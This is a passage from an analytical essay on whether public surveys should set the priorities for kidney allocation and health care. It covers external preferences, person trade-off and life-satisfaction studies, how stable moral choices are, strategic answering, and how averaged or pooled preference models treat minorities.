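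Bourguignon and Mossé argue that anyone who would toss a coin in the sore throat case should reject this reasoning, because one extra case of mild illness would determine whether someone lives. A weighted sum avoids this problem, since adding the same benefits to both sides changes nothing, but it also allows enough sore throats to outweigh a life.

### The authority of public opinion

These arguments support counting certain facts about patients, but they give no reason to count strangers' opinions about those facts. One possible reason is that people want their hospitals to reflect their values, and a planner can satisfy that wish by following the weights. Harsanyi's theorem might even seem to require the planner to do so, because its utilities can include preferences about other people.

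The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting such preferences. He distinguished personal preferences, which are about what we ourselves receive, from external preferences, which are about what others receive. In one of his examples, many healthy citizens are racists who would rather a scarce medicine went to a white patient than to a black patient who needs it more, and their preferences could tip the total in the white patient's favour. Counting external preferences undermines the equal treatment that made adding up preferences seem fair, because a patient's chances then depend on how many other people respect or like that patient.

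Learned weights come entirely from external preferences, because the respondents were not competing for the kidney themselves. Dworkin's objection also applies when the weights only break ties, although less is at stake. In an example of Scanlon's, an accident at a broadcasting station leaves a worker called Jones in agony, and we can help him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup final that countless people are watching. Almost everyone would help Jones. If the pleasure of watching football cannot count against his pain, it is hard to see why the satisfaction of seeing a favoured patient chosen should count against another patient's chance of a kidney.

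A planner can avoid this objection by treating the answers as moral judgements rather than wishes. Freedman and colleagues asked who should receive the kidney, and many respondents presumably tried to be fair. Their answers may therefore be evidence about what is right, and the planner need not count their satisfaction as a benefit. But the planner would need to know how reliable the evidence is. Munoz-Dardé, a philosopher who has written about numbers in social policy, thinks our intuitions about these cases are unstable and can favour first one policy and then another. The respondents also gave no reasons, so a planner could not tell a good judgement from a prejudice.

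In later work, Harsanyi argued against counting clearly antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarianism comes from goodwill towards others, and that goodwill does not oblige us to help people harm one another. This rule would exclude the preference of a respondent who voted against heavy drinkers out of spite, but not that of one who thought heavy drinkers would benefit less.

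Someone would still have to decide which preferences are antisocial. The USC seminar puts a similar question to Kamm, asking whether the grounds for calling a preference unreasonable would largely determine what is fair. If so, much of the result depends on the planner's own values, and the survey adds less than it appears to.

Dworkin used his argument to defend individual rights that a majority can't override. Such rights would limit which attributes a survey may include. Freedman and colleagues excluded race because most of their respondents rejected it, so a different sample could have led them to include it. A right against racial discrimination would exclude race whatever the respondents thought.

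Supporters of using public opinion reply that someone has to choose the priorities, and that specialists have no special authority on moral questions. Doctors can estimate how long a patient will live, but their training doesn't tell them how much a long life should count. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which patients would receive dialysis, which was then scarce, and favoured those it considered most valuable to society. Critics called this an insult to equality. A public survey would at least show whether other people shared the committee's values, and everyone could see the resulting weights.

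This is a reason not to leave the choice to a committee, but it does not show that a survey has democratic authority. Voters can hear arguments, organise, change their minds and remove the people who govern them, and courts can protect minorities from their decisions. The 289 respondents did none of this, had no responsibility for the policy, and most would never have to live with its results. Taurek's example of the ship suggests asking the people who share the resource, which in an exchange would mean patients and donors.

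Weights are also not always necessary, because a planner can draw lots when two matchings help the same number of people. Someone must still decide to hold the lottery, but can defend it to every patient without saying that some of them matter less. When the matchings differ in size, a lottery may result in fewer transplants, so there is more need to judge priorities. The democratic argument is therefore stronger in the cases where the tie-breaking rule does not use public opinion. If citizens are entitled to set priorities, a planner needs a separate reason to stop them from choosing one patient over two.

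One such reason is that opinion should decide only where moral reasons do not settle the choice. Wasserman (2024) examines proposals to set health priorities in two steps, in which a planner identifies the acceptable options and a deliberative process then chooses one. Anders Herlitz would restrict the second step to options that are on a par, meaning none is better than another, though they are not exactly equal. This resembles the tie-breaking rule, but it may give the public more to decide. If 94 transplants that give many more years of life are on a par with 95 that give fewer, the public could choose either.

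## Can the public supply the trade-offs a sum needs?

Freedman and colleagues' survey only compared one patient with one other, so the obvious fix is to ask people how much more one person's benefit matters than another's. Health economists have long asked such questions, and two recent British surveys measured how much more the public wants to help people whose lives are going badly. A planner can add up the resulting numbers, but they depend heavily on how the question is asked, and some people change their minds when they see the same choice again.

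### Asking how many people

In a person trade-off question, a respondent compares two groups whose members would each gain the same amount of health, and says how large one group must be to matter as much as the other. Suppose a programme could relieve the pain of 100 children or of some number of adults. A respondent who finds the options equally good when there are 120 adults gives a child a weight of 1.2 relative to an adult. In general, if n₁ people of type 1 matter as much as n₂ people of type 2, then

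w₁ / w₂ = n₂ / n₁

A planner could ask how many transplants for 70-year-olds would be as good as ten for 30-year-olds. If a respondent says 15, ten younger patients outweigh 14 older ones but not 16. Because the answer is a number of transplants, the planner can use it in a sum without converting it.

In *Are health gains to children and adolescents more important than health gains to adults?*, Peasgood, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2026) put person trade-off questions to 2,098 people. They varied the ages of the children and adults and the kind of health gain. On average, respondents gave priority to children over the age of four. Support was strong for relieving children's pain, which had weights of at least 1.2. The weights for very young children depended on the kind of gain.

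A weight of 1.2 is small compared with the differences between the kidney scores. If it applied to transplants, five favoured patients would count the same as six others, and six would outweigh seven. With the Bradley-Terry scores, one 30-year-old outweighs 14 people aged 70. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because one was about children and equal health gains, while respondents to the kidney survey may have assumed that younger patients would gain more years. But we would expect this contrast if the kidney scores mostly measure how widely people agree.

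Peasgood and colleagues also describe their respondents' views as polarised, which makes the average hard to interpret. Suppose one person thinks a child counts as much as two adults, and another thinks an adult counts as much as two children. A child's weight relative to an adult's is then 2 or 0.5, and the mean of 1.25 gives children more weight. Recording the adult's weight instead produces the same two numbers, so the mean gives adults more weight. A geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers' product, is 1 in both cases. The planner therefore has to choose how to average the answers before the survey can provide a weight.

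The answers should also be consistent with each other. If ten 20-year-olds matter as much as 15 people aged 40, and ten 40-year-olds matter as much as 20 people aged 60, then ten 20-year-olds should matter as much as 30 people aged 60. Dolan and Tsuchiya, in *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, examined whether one answer can be inferred from two others in this way. If a respondent compares 20-year-olds with 60-year-olds directly and answers 20 instead of 30, the planner has two weights for the same pair, and a sum can use only one of them. The conflict would not affect a tie-breaking rule, since both answers put the 20-year-olds first.

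*A qualitative study to understand public views on the relative value of health gains*, which used interviews to explore the reasons for Australians' choices, reports that ten participants felt uncomfortable making them and warns that this could affect the validity of the results. Thinking about how well children cope with illness also led some participants to give priority to children and others to adults.

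Less direct questions may be easier to answer, but they can produce contradictions. *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care?*, a German survey, included abstract questions that allowed people to put the elderly ahead of everyone else and also put children ahead of everyone else, which no health service could do. Respondents also chose between options that differed in several attributes, a format that rules out this contradiction. In those choices, age had a relative weight of about 12 out of 100, compared with 25 for health status and 50 for quality of life. Freedman and colleagues' patient profiles did not mention quality of life, so their respondents could not put it ahead of age.

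### A formula for the public's priorities

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked how the importance of improving someone's life depends on how satisfied that person already is. The polling company YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults for them in August 2025. Respondents rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then saw how the rest of the population had answered.

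The main question was how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from various starting levels. Layard and Oparina fixed the value of moving someone from 2 to 3 at 100. Respondents then set a dial between 0 and 100 for each of the seven higher steps. The scale started at 2 because only about 1% of people in the UK report a lower level, and respondents might have struggled to imagine such lives.

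| Step | Median answer | Value from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 (fixed) | 100 |
| 3 to 4 | 83 | 82 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 | 72 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 | 64 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 | 59 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 | 55 |
| 8 to 9 | 50 | 51 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 | 49 |

The median respondent thus considered the lowest step about twice as important as the highest. Layard and Oparina summarise the answers with a formula that economists often use for income. If Uᵢ is person i's life satisfaction, social welfare is

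S = k / (1 − α) × Σ Uᵢ¹⁻ᵅ

where k sets the units and α measures aversion to inequality. A small improvement for someone at level U is then worth kU⁻ᵅ. If α is 0, every point counts equally and the planner simply adds up satisfaction. As α grows, the worst-off person counts for more and more, until nobody else matters.

Their estimate of α is 0.48. Under the formula, if an improvement at level 2 is worth 100, an improvement at level U is worth 100 × (2/U)⁰·⁴⁸. At level 8, this is 100 × 0.25⁰·⁴⁸, or about 51. The last column of the table gives the values for all the steps. The formula fits the answers well at both ends but is up to ten points too low in the middle.

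Since 0.48 is close to a half, social welfare is roughly the sum of the square roots of people's life satisfaction. Unlike a kidney, life satisfaction comes in degrees, so the square root can apply to each person, not only to groups.

Layard and Oparina give an example with two policies that cost the same. One would raise 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and the other would raise 1,500 people from 8 to 9. Without weights, the second is better because it adds 500 more points of satisfaction. With the median answers as weights, the first is worth 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 and the second 1,500 × 50 = 75,000. Square roots lead to the same choice:

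1,000 × (√3 − √2) ≈ 318

1,500 × (√9 − √8) ≈ 257

The smaller group therefore outweighs the larger one. By the median answers, the second policy would have to help more than 2,000 people to outweigh the first.

The same weights could occasionally lead to one fewer transplant. Suppose a kidney would raise one kind of patient from 4 to 6 and another kind from 7 to 9. Adding the values of the steps gives 152 for the first patient and 110 for the second. Three patients of the first kind would then outweigh four of the second (456 against 440), but two would not outweigh three. These weights depend on how badly a patient's life is going rather than on whether respondents approve of the patient, so they avoid some of the moral objections to counting age or drinking. However, the survey had no questions about death, so its results can't be used to compare a better life with a longer one.

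α varied between groups. It was 0.53 among people who rated their own lives at 7 and 0.14 among those who rated theirs at 10. It was 0.55 for respondents under 35 and 0.36 for those aged 55 and over. It was also higher for men than for women. People with household incomes of at least £60,000 were more averse to inequality than those with less than £20,000. Layard and Oparina found no significant differences between the nations of the UK.

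Under the formula, the choice between the two policies changes when α is about 0.29. The groups who rated their own lives at 9 and 10 had values of 0.24 and 0.14, so a planner who used only their answers would choose the second policy.

### When the question makes no sense

Many respondents struggled with the task. Layard and Oparina asked them afterwards whether the questions made sense and how easy they were to answer.

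| Rating | Made sense: share of respondents | α | Easy to answer: share of respondents | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not at all / very difficult) | 21% | −0.10 | 16% | −0.09 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.36 | 17% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.43 | 27% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.68 | 19% | 0.64 |
| 5 (completely / very easy) | 27% | 0.61 | 21% | 0.51 |

People who found the question senseless or very difficult tended to give every step the same value, which implies almost no aversion to inequality. Layard and Oparina conclude that confusion may have lowered their overall estimate of 0.48, and that the public's real aversion may be higher.

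That is plausible, but someone who sincerely believes that a point of satisfaction matters equally wherever it goes would also give equal values. A planner can't tell from the answers alone who held this view and who was confused. Leaving out everyone who struggled would make the answers more consistent but the group less representative, because respondents with more education found the questions clearer and easier.

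The estimate also depends on smaller decisions. Layard and Oparina left the fixed step out of their calculation because respondents had not chosen its value, and including it lowers α to 0.39. They also dropped 353 answers of zero, because zero has no logarithm, and counting these gives 0.42. Estimating the average instead of the median gives 0.62. A planner would still choose the first policy in the example with any of these values, but a closer decision might depend on which value the planner used.

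Another difficulty is that the dial stopped at 100, so respondents could not say that a higher step mattered more than the lowest one. They also did not have to give anything up. Someone may set the dial to 50 because a step seems moderately important, without meaning that two people at that level matter as much as one at the bottom. The calculation for the two policies works only if 50 does mean that. In a person trade-off question, respondents would make this comparison directly.

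### A larger number from gambles

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked people to accept losses for some in return for gains for others. They recruited 300 UK adults to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 297. Participants read descriptions of five people's work, relationships and physical fitness, and rated how satisfied each person would be. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

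Participants then imagined that they were policymakers. In one question, a policy would give everyone a life that participants typically rated at 6. An alternative would give most people a life at 8 and the rest a life at 4. At first, half of the population would lose under the alternative. If a participant refused it, the researchers lowered the share to one in five, one in ten, one in a hundred and so on, down to one in a million. Participants knew that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose.

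The point at which someone accepts shows how heavily they weigh losses. If a participant is indifferent when a share p of people would lose, then

p × loss = (1 − p) × gain

so a loss counts (1 − p)/p times as much as a gain. The median participant refused when one person in five would lose and accepted when it was one in ten. Cooper and colleagues placed the point of indifference between the two, at about one in seven, which gives a ratio of 6.1. But any ratio between 4 and 9 would fit the same answers, because participants saw no shares between one in five and one in ten.

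When participants faced similar gambles with their own lives, the median ratio was only 2.2. Overall, 79% were averse to personal risk, 87% were averse to inequality, and 73% were more averse to inequality than to personal risk. Cooper and colleagues found no link between these attitudes and people's politics. Most participants were more cautious about other people's lives than about their own, which is a difficulty for Harsanyi's argument because it treats a choice for society as a gamble in which we have an equal chance of being anyone.

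Layard and Oparina compared the two surveys by giving a rise from 2 to 4 a value of 100 in each. A rise from 8 to 10 is then worth more than 50 in their own survey, but between about 2 and just over 12 in the gambles, depending on how one combines participants' answers. The lowest figure comes from a ratio of 4, the median across all the gambles that did not involve death. Each two-point rise is then worth a quarter of the one below it, so the values fall from 100 to 25, 6.25 and about 1.6. Because the ratio is applied three times, a modest error in it greatly changes the value of the last rise. With a ratio of 2.2, that rise would be worth about 9.

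Studies of income also seem to find higher values of α with indirect questions than with direct ones. Layard and Oparina report that α is usually between 0.1 and 0.5 when people are asked directly whether to take money from someone richer and give part of it to someone poorer. When the question is indirect, and people compare a more equal society with one that is richer on average, α ranges from 1 to more than 3.

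People often overestimate small chances, which may explain part of the difference. Cooper and colleagues repeated their calculations with a correction for this. Average life satisfaction in the UK is 7.45, but without the correction, participants' choices implied that the country's distribution was only as good as one in which everyone had the same score, somewhere between 5.69 and 6.99. A typical correction reduced the gap from the average from 0.46–1.76 points to 0.30–0.74, so aversion to inequality became weaker but did not disappear. The researchers warn that they had to extrapolate, because earlier studies had not measured how people treat chances below one in a hundred.

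Death changed the answers most. When the choice was between everyone staying at a very low level and most people rising while a few died, the median ratio was 30.6. Some participants refused the gamble even when only one person in a million would die, and no finite weight describes that answer. They acted as if survival came before any improvement in other people's lives, which is a strict order of priorities like the one in the tie-breaking rule. Another 5% of participants could not complete either the personal or the social gambles. Some of those who left gambles unfinished said they were uncomfortable with choices about death or found it hard to decide for others.

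### The same choice, days later

Even a well-designed question is of limited use if people answer it differently a week later. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* describes two studies in which participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their attributes reordered. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions.

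When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals almost never changed their answers. For the three most divisive pairs in the second study, participants gave their own usual answer only 86% to 88% of the time. Just five of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

People do not seem to change their answers mainly out of carelessness. In the second study, participants could correct a choice before confirming it, but did so in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and found that people changed their minds most often when the model gave the two patients similar scores.

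They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% to 75% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers. When the researchers simulated people who followed fixed rules without error, the models from different sessions still agreed on only about 88% of pairs. So the method may account for more than half of the apparent change within a person.

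In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with 1,410 participants and up to five sessions. They described each patient by eight attributes, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often when each patient had some advantages over the other.

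Keswani and colleagues then sorted participants by how consistent their answers were and how much the models fitted to each session differed. They classed 147 people as stable on both measures, 153 as unstable on both and the remaining 104 as stable on only one. The stable participants relied more and more on the attribute they cared about most. Those unstable on both measures kept using many attributes and changed how much importance they gave each.

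These changes made people's choices harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each participant's answers and tested it on other answers from the same person. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable in both respects than for those who were stable in both. A small language model trained on all participants' answers had a gap of only 5 points but made more errors overall. In three of four tests, a model trained on one session also became less accurate for the least stable participants as they answered more questions.

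A planner cannot tell from the choices alone whether such changes are improvements. Someone who gradually considers fewer attributes may have worked out what matters, which would make the later answers better evidence, or may be tired, which would make the earlier ones better. Keswani and colleagues suggest that researchers also ask people why they made their choices.

Knowing how consistent people are does not help much in predicting their choices. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, used repeated kidney choices collected by the same research group at Duke University. They added a measure of consistency to models that predicted the participants' choices as a group. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and it fell in some tests.

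These studies measured changes in individuals' answers. Pooled answers may be steadier because opposite changes cancel out, but this helps little when the public is evenly divided. In one of the divisive pairs, respondents chose the more popular patient only 53% of the time and gave their own usual answer only 86% of the time. The other patient could easily come out ahead in the next survey.

### Permission to treat people equally

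Forcing respondents to choose between two patients can change the results, as the earlier test with a coin-flip option showed. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) raised a similar objection to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. When they gave people the option of treating everyone equally, most wanted the car to ignore age, gender and social status.

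A supporter of forced choices can reply that people who want equal treatment have no reason to favour either side. Their answers should cancel out, so any clear majority must come from people with a real preference. But this holds only if people who want equal treatment choose at random. Someone might save the younger of two people when forced to choose and still want public policy to ignore age. A forced choice would not record that view about policy.

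Random answers can also cause trouble when they cancel out exactly. Suppose 90 out of 100 respondents want equal treatment and choose at random, while the other ten always choose the younger patient. The younger patient wins by 55 votes to 45. The tie-breaking rule then lets those ten people decide every tie of this kind, although the other 90 wanted no preference. Summing the Bradley-Terry scores would also give the ten some influence, since the younger patient's score would be 1.22 times the older patient's, just enough for five younger patients to outweigh six older ones.

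Person trade-off questions can avoid the problem, because a respondent can say that two groups of the same size matter equally. In *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, Peasgood, Bailey and colleagues (2024) planned to test what happens when respondents may explicitly call two groups equivalent. If the public wanted equal weights, the planner's two rules would agree, because the weighted sum would be largest for the matching with the most transplants and neither rule would favour one patient over another in a tie.

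### Errors of size and errors of order

The weights from the direct questions and the gambles differ in how much they favor the worst-off, but both sets give them the most weight. A planner who used either set only to break ties would therefore choose to raise one person from 2 to 4 rather than another from 8 to 10.

Under the weighted-sum rule, the planner also needs to know how many people must gain at the top to outweigh one person's gain at the bottom. By the median answers in Layard and Oparina's survey, a rise from 8 to 10 is worth about 54% of a rise from 2 to 4, so two people are enough. With the values from the gambles, it takes at least eight people and perhaps 65. In both surveys, the lower rise is worth more, but the size of the difference varies enough that the planner could help different people depending on which survey is used.

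Inconsistent answers can have the same effect. Suppose 70% of respondents really prefer patient A to patient B, but everyone gives the opposite answer 12% of the time. The share who choose A is then

0.70 × 0.88 + 0.30 × 0.12 = 0.652

The errors reduce the odds in A's favour from 2.33 to 1.87. If the planner sums weights based on these odds, one patient like A outweighs two like B before the errors but not after them. The order is unchanged because A still has the majority. The same is true of any majority, as long as people reverse their answers less than half the time and are equally likely to do so in either direction.

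Errors in how the public ranks two patients matter under both rules. If 51% of respondents prefer patient C this month and 49% do next month, either rule switches the kidney from C to the other patient when everything else is equal. Such reversals are most likely for pairs that divide respondents closely, where individuals also change their answers most often. A planner who uses the weights only to break ties can handle these reversals by repeating the survey and drawing lots between patients whose order changes.

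Errors of size are harder to deal with because the planner has to use some number. The planner can try the whole range of plausible weights and see whether the choice changes. In Layard and Oparina's example, the planner should help the 1,000 people whether α is 0.39, 0.48 or 0.62. But if the other policy helped 1,800 people instead of 1,500, the formula would favour the 1,000 only when α was above 0.42. The planner would then have to decide whether to count the answers of zero before choosing whom to help.

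## Whose views an average expresses

Some of the disagreement in a survey comes from people changing their minds, but much of it would remain even if everyone were consistent. A planner has to turn many people's views into one set of weights. Freedman and colleagues pooled all the answers and fitted one model to them, as if one inconsistent person had answered every question. The alternative is to fit a model to each person's answers and average the results, as Noothigattu and colleagues proposed in 2018 for the Moral Machine survey on self-driving cars.

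Their method represents each respondent with a preference vector, which lists one weight for each attribute. An option's score is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its weight. The method averages the respondents' vectors into one for the whole population, and the car or the kidney exchange picks the option that scores higher using the averaged vector.

### How often a minority gets its way

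Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine what averaging does to a minority. They imagine two groups, and the members of each group all have the same vector. Every vector has a length of 1, so only its direction matters, and the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction. The groups then disagree on a share of choices equal to the angle between their vectors divided by 180 degrees. Groups whose vectors are 90 degrees apart disagree half the time, and groups with opposite vectors always disagree.

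The average lies between the two vectors, closer to the majority's. The minority wins this share of the disputed cases:

angle between the average and the majority's vector / angle between the two groups' vectors

Suppose 70% of respondents care only about age and 30% care only about drinking. The two groups' vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart. The average is (0.7, 0.3), about 23.2 degrees from the majority's vector, so the minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26%, of the disputes. The table below applies the formula to a 30% minority at other angles. These are new calculations, not figures from the paper.

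| Angle between the groups | Choices in dispute | Angle from majority to average | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 29.6% |
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |

The minority never gets its full 30% of the influence, and its share falls as the groups' views diverge. When the two groups' vectors point in nearly opposite directions, they largely cancel, and the remainder points in the majority's direction. A minority therefore has nearly proportional influence over the few cases in dispute if it agrees with the majority about most things, but little influence if it disagrees about most of them.

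Minorities can do even worse in a survey like Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey, which gave each attribute only two values. With an average of (0.7, 0.3), the minority wins only if the difference in drinking is more than 2.3 times the difference in age. If each difference counts as one unit, the groups disagree only when a young heavy drinker competes with an older patient who rarely drinks, and the majority wins every time.

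### Answering strategically

The analysis so far assumes that everyone answers honestly. Feffer and colleagues also treat the survey as a game in which each group chooses what vector to report, trying to bring the average as close as possible to its true views. They look for a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a pair of non-random reports where neither group could do better by changing only its own.

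They prove that in any such equilibrium the average matches the majority's true vector, so the majority wins every dispute. The majority has more than half of the weight, so it can offset whatever the minority reports. If the average pointed anywhere else, the majority would want to change its report, and the pair of reports would not be an equilibrium.

In the example with age and drinking, the minority honestly reports (0, 1). The majority reports about (0.90, −0.43), which pretends to favour heavy drinkers. The average is then

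0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) ≈ (0.63, 0)

This ignores drinking altogether. The minority cannot improve on its honest report, and its share of the disputes falls from 26% to zero.

A minority can also gain from strategic answers if the majority stays honest. A 30% minority whose true vector is 150 degrees from the majority's does best by reporting one about 115 degrees away. It then appears more moderate and wins about 17% of the disputes instead of 12.5%.

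Sometimes there is no equilibrium. A minority with share α can move the average away from the majority's report by at most the angle whose sine is α/(1 − α). For a 30% minority, this angle is about 25 degrees, and an equilibrium exists only if the groups' true vectors are less than 155 degrees apart. For a 45% minority, the vectors must be less than about 125 degrees apart. If they are further apart than the limit, at least one group always has a reason to change its report, so the weights might depend on which group adjusted last.

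Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group need not collude to answer strategically, as long as each knows the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Freedman and colleagues' respondents could hardly have known either, and had little to gain. Patients, surgeons and patient organisations would have more at stake and might know roughly what the others thought. A real exchange has good reasons to consult them, but should expect more strategic answers from them.

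The assumption that each group is uniform makes the exact percentages hard to apply to a real survey. Someone in the minority on age may be in the majority on drinking, so the same people need not lose every time. The model also counts all disputes equally, so a group that loses only cases it hardly cares about looks as badly off as one that loses the cases it cares about most. Feffer and colleagues say they chose uniform groups to make the weakness of averaging clear, and that variation within groups would not simply remove that weakness.

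### When a pooled fit overrides its respondents

Pooling all the answers into one fit also has problems. Social choice theorists test voting methods against axioms, which are conditions a good method should meet. Pareto optimality requires the final ranking to put one option above another if every respondent does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists.

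*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that a Bradley-Terry fit based on attributes can violate both. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the theorem also covers a broad class of similar methods. To see how a fit can contradict everyone, suppose 70% of respondents to a kidney survey favour patients with jobs and young children. The other 30% think such patients already have more support and would rather help those with neither.

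| Attribute | Weight for the 70% | Weight for the 30% | Weight in the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time job | 1 | −4 | 0.85 |
| Two young children | 5 | −4 | 0.85 |
| One young child | 2.5 | −2 | 0.42 |

Respondents say only whether a job should count in a patient's favour and whether having two children should. They split 70 to 30 on both questions, so the fitted model gives both attributes the same weight, the logarithm of 70/30. One child is assumed to count half as much as two, so the model ranks a patient with a job and no children above a patient with one child and no job. Yet every respondent would choose the parent, because some value one child at 2.5 and a job at 1, and the rest value one child at −2 and a job at −4.

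In this example, asking respondents about those two patients could have prevented the mistake. The theorem is stronger because it holds even when respondents compare every pair. Its proof uses two almost identical options, so everyone's agreement about them hardly affects the fit.

Averaging individual weights would rank these patients correctly, with a score of 1.15 for the parent and −0.5 for the patient with a job. If every person's weights give the same option the higher score, any average of those weights does too. But this method requires estimating each person's weights first, which takes more questions per person.

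The scores that Freedman and colleagues used as weights avoid part of the problem, because each patient profile got its own score instead of one built from its attributes. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* reports an earlier result that scores fitted this way never reverse a unanimous preference. They can still contradict a majority, even if respondents compare every pair equally often. The kidney scores ranked a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank above a 30-year-old heavy drinker who had had cancer, although a narrow majority preferred the younger patient. The attribute-based version of the scores also ranks the older patient higher.

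Overriding a majority is not always a fault. In Feffer and colleagues' model, the minority wins a dispute only when the majority loses it, so under a method that always followed the majority, the minority would never win. But the kidney scores favoured the 70-year-old because of votes about other pairs, not because the minority was due a win, and a different set of profiles might have changed the order.

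Researchers have begun to fix some of these faults. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that still relies on attributes but violates the two axioms less often than the Bradley-Terry fit. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a 2025 method that reweights the answers to make the fit robust to clones, near-copies of an option already on the list. Both methods leave open how much influence a minority should have.

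### Medians and randomly chosen respondents

A planner could take the median of each attribute's weight instead of the mean. One person then can't move the result by exaggerating, and in Feffer and colleagues' model neither group gains by lying. But if 70% of respondents have the same weights, those weights are the medians, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The planner could instead use the geometric median, which is the vector of weights with the smallest total distance to all the respondents' vectors, but respondents can sometimes manipulate it.

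The planner could instead pick one respondent at random and follow that person's weights, a method called random dictatorship. A 30% minority then wins 30% of the disputes on average, however far apart the groups are. Nobody has a reason to lie, since a respondent's answers matter only if the planner picks that respondent. Feffer and colleagues also report the usual objections that the method leaves much to chance and ignores everyone except the person chosen, which may be unacceptable for momentous decisions. People may also trust a colleague's judgement more than a random stranger's.

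A random draw also has a drawback when a few people care strongly about something that most people mildly oppose, because it will usually follow the majority. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that in the worst case the method achieves almost none of the total satisfaction that the best choices would give respondents. They then measure the loss on real answers, as a share of the largest possible gain over tossing a coin for every choice.

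| Survey | Average size of the majority | Satisfaction lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83% | 15.7% |
| Answers from language models | 80% | 26.0% |
| Charitable food distribution | 76% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 71% | 41.8% |

The average majorities can be calculated from the margins in the paper. The loss was smallest for kidneys, where respondents mostly agreed on which way an attribute should count but not on how much. The measure behind these figures is questionable, because Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate how much people care from how consistently they choose, so an indecisive person who cares a great deal gets little weight.

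They also show that a pooled fit can substitute for a randomly chosen respondent if the planner uses its scores as odds. When patients i and j compete, i would receive the kidney with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). If the patients who compete resemble those in the survey, respondents would on average be as satisfied as if one of them, picked at random, had made each choice. A planner who always chooses the patient with the higher score loses this proportionality.

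Using the scores as odds does not always remove the incentive to answer strategically. If people answer inconsistently when two patients seem similar, a respondent can gain influence by answering more decisively than they feel. The incentive disappears only if everyone already chooses their preferred patient every time.

### Sampling from a range of views

Freedman tried a related method in 2020 on the answers from the kidney survey. The model estimates a bell-shaped distribution of weights across the population instead of a single weight for each attribute. Whenever a new pair joins the simulated exchange, the software draws a set of weights from this distribution and uses it to score every patient who could receive a kidney from that pair's donor. The weights represent a random view from the population, not the donor's own. The software still considers only matchings with the largest possible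 number of transplants.

Freedman ran three versions of the exchange 50 times each, with five simulated years per run. All three matched about 62% of patients. To compare them, she recorded each recipient's rank among the eight profiles, with 1 as the best, according to the weights drawn for the recipient's donor. The table shows the median of the average ranks from the 50 runs.

| How the exchange broke ties | Median average rank |
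|---|---|
| No weights | 4.06 |
| One set of weights from the pooled fit | 3.66 |
| Weights drawn from the distribution | 3.24 |

Using one set of weights improved the rank, and drawing the weights improved it further by about the same amount. But the measure is biased towards the new method, because the software chose recipients with the same drawn weights that later determined their ranks. A fairer test would use the rankings of real respondents whose answers were not used in the model. Still, patients with unpopular profiles did better than under the single set of weights, because some draws favoured them.

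The bell shape is also an assumption. If most people cared only about age or only about drinking, many draws from the distribution could fall in between, where there are few real people. Picking an actual respondent would avoid this, but would require reliable weights for each person.

A survey has to ask each person more than one question to learn how views vary. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that one comparison per respondent is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, but not to learn how much utility varies between people. Two comparisons per respondent are enough to recover the whole distribution. An earlier result showed that comparisons cannot always reveal average utility. Ge and colleagues reach a more positive result because they assume that everyone's vector has the same length, which means that no one has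 stronger preferences overall than anyone else. They also assume a very large population and complete freedom in choosing the questions.

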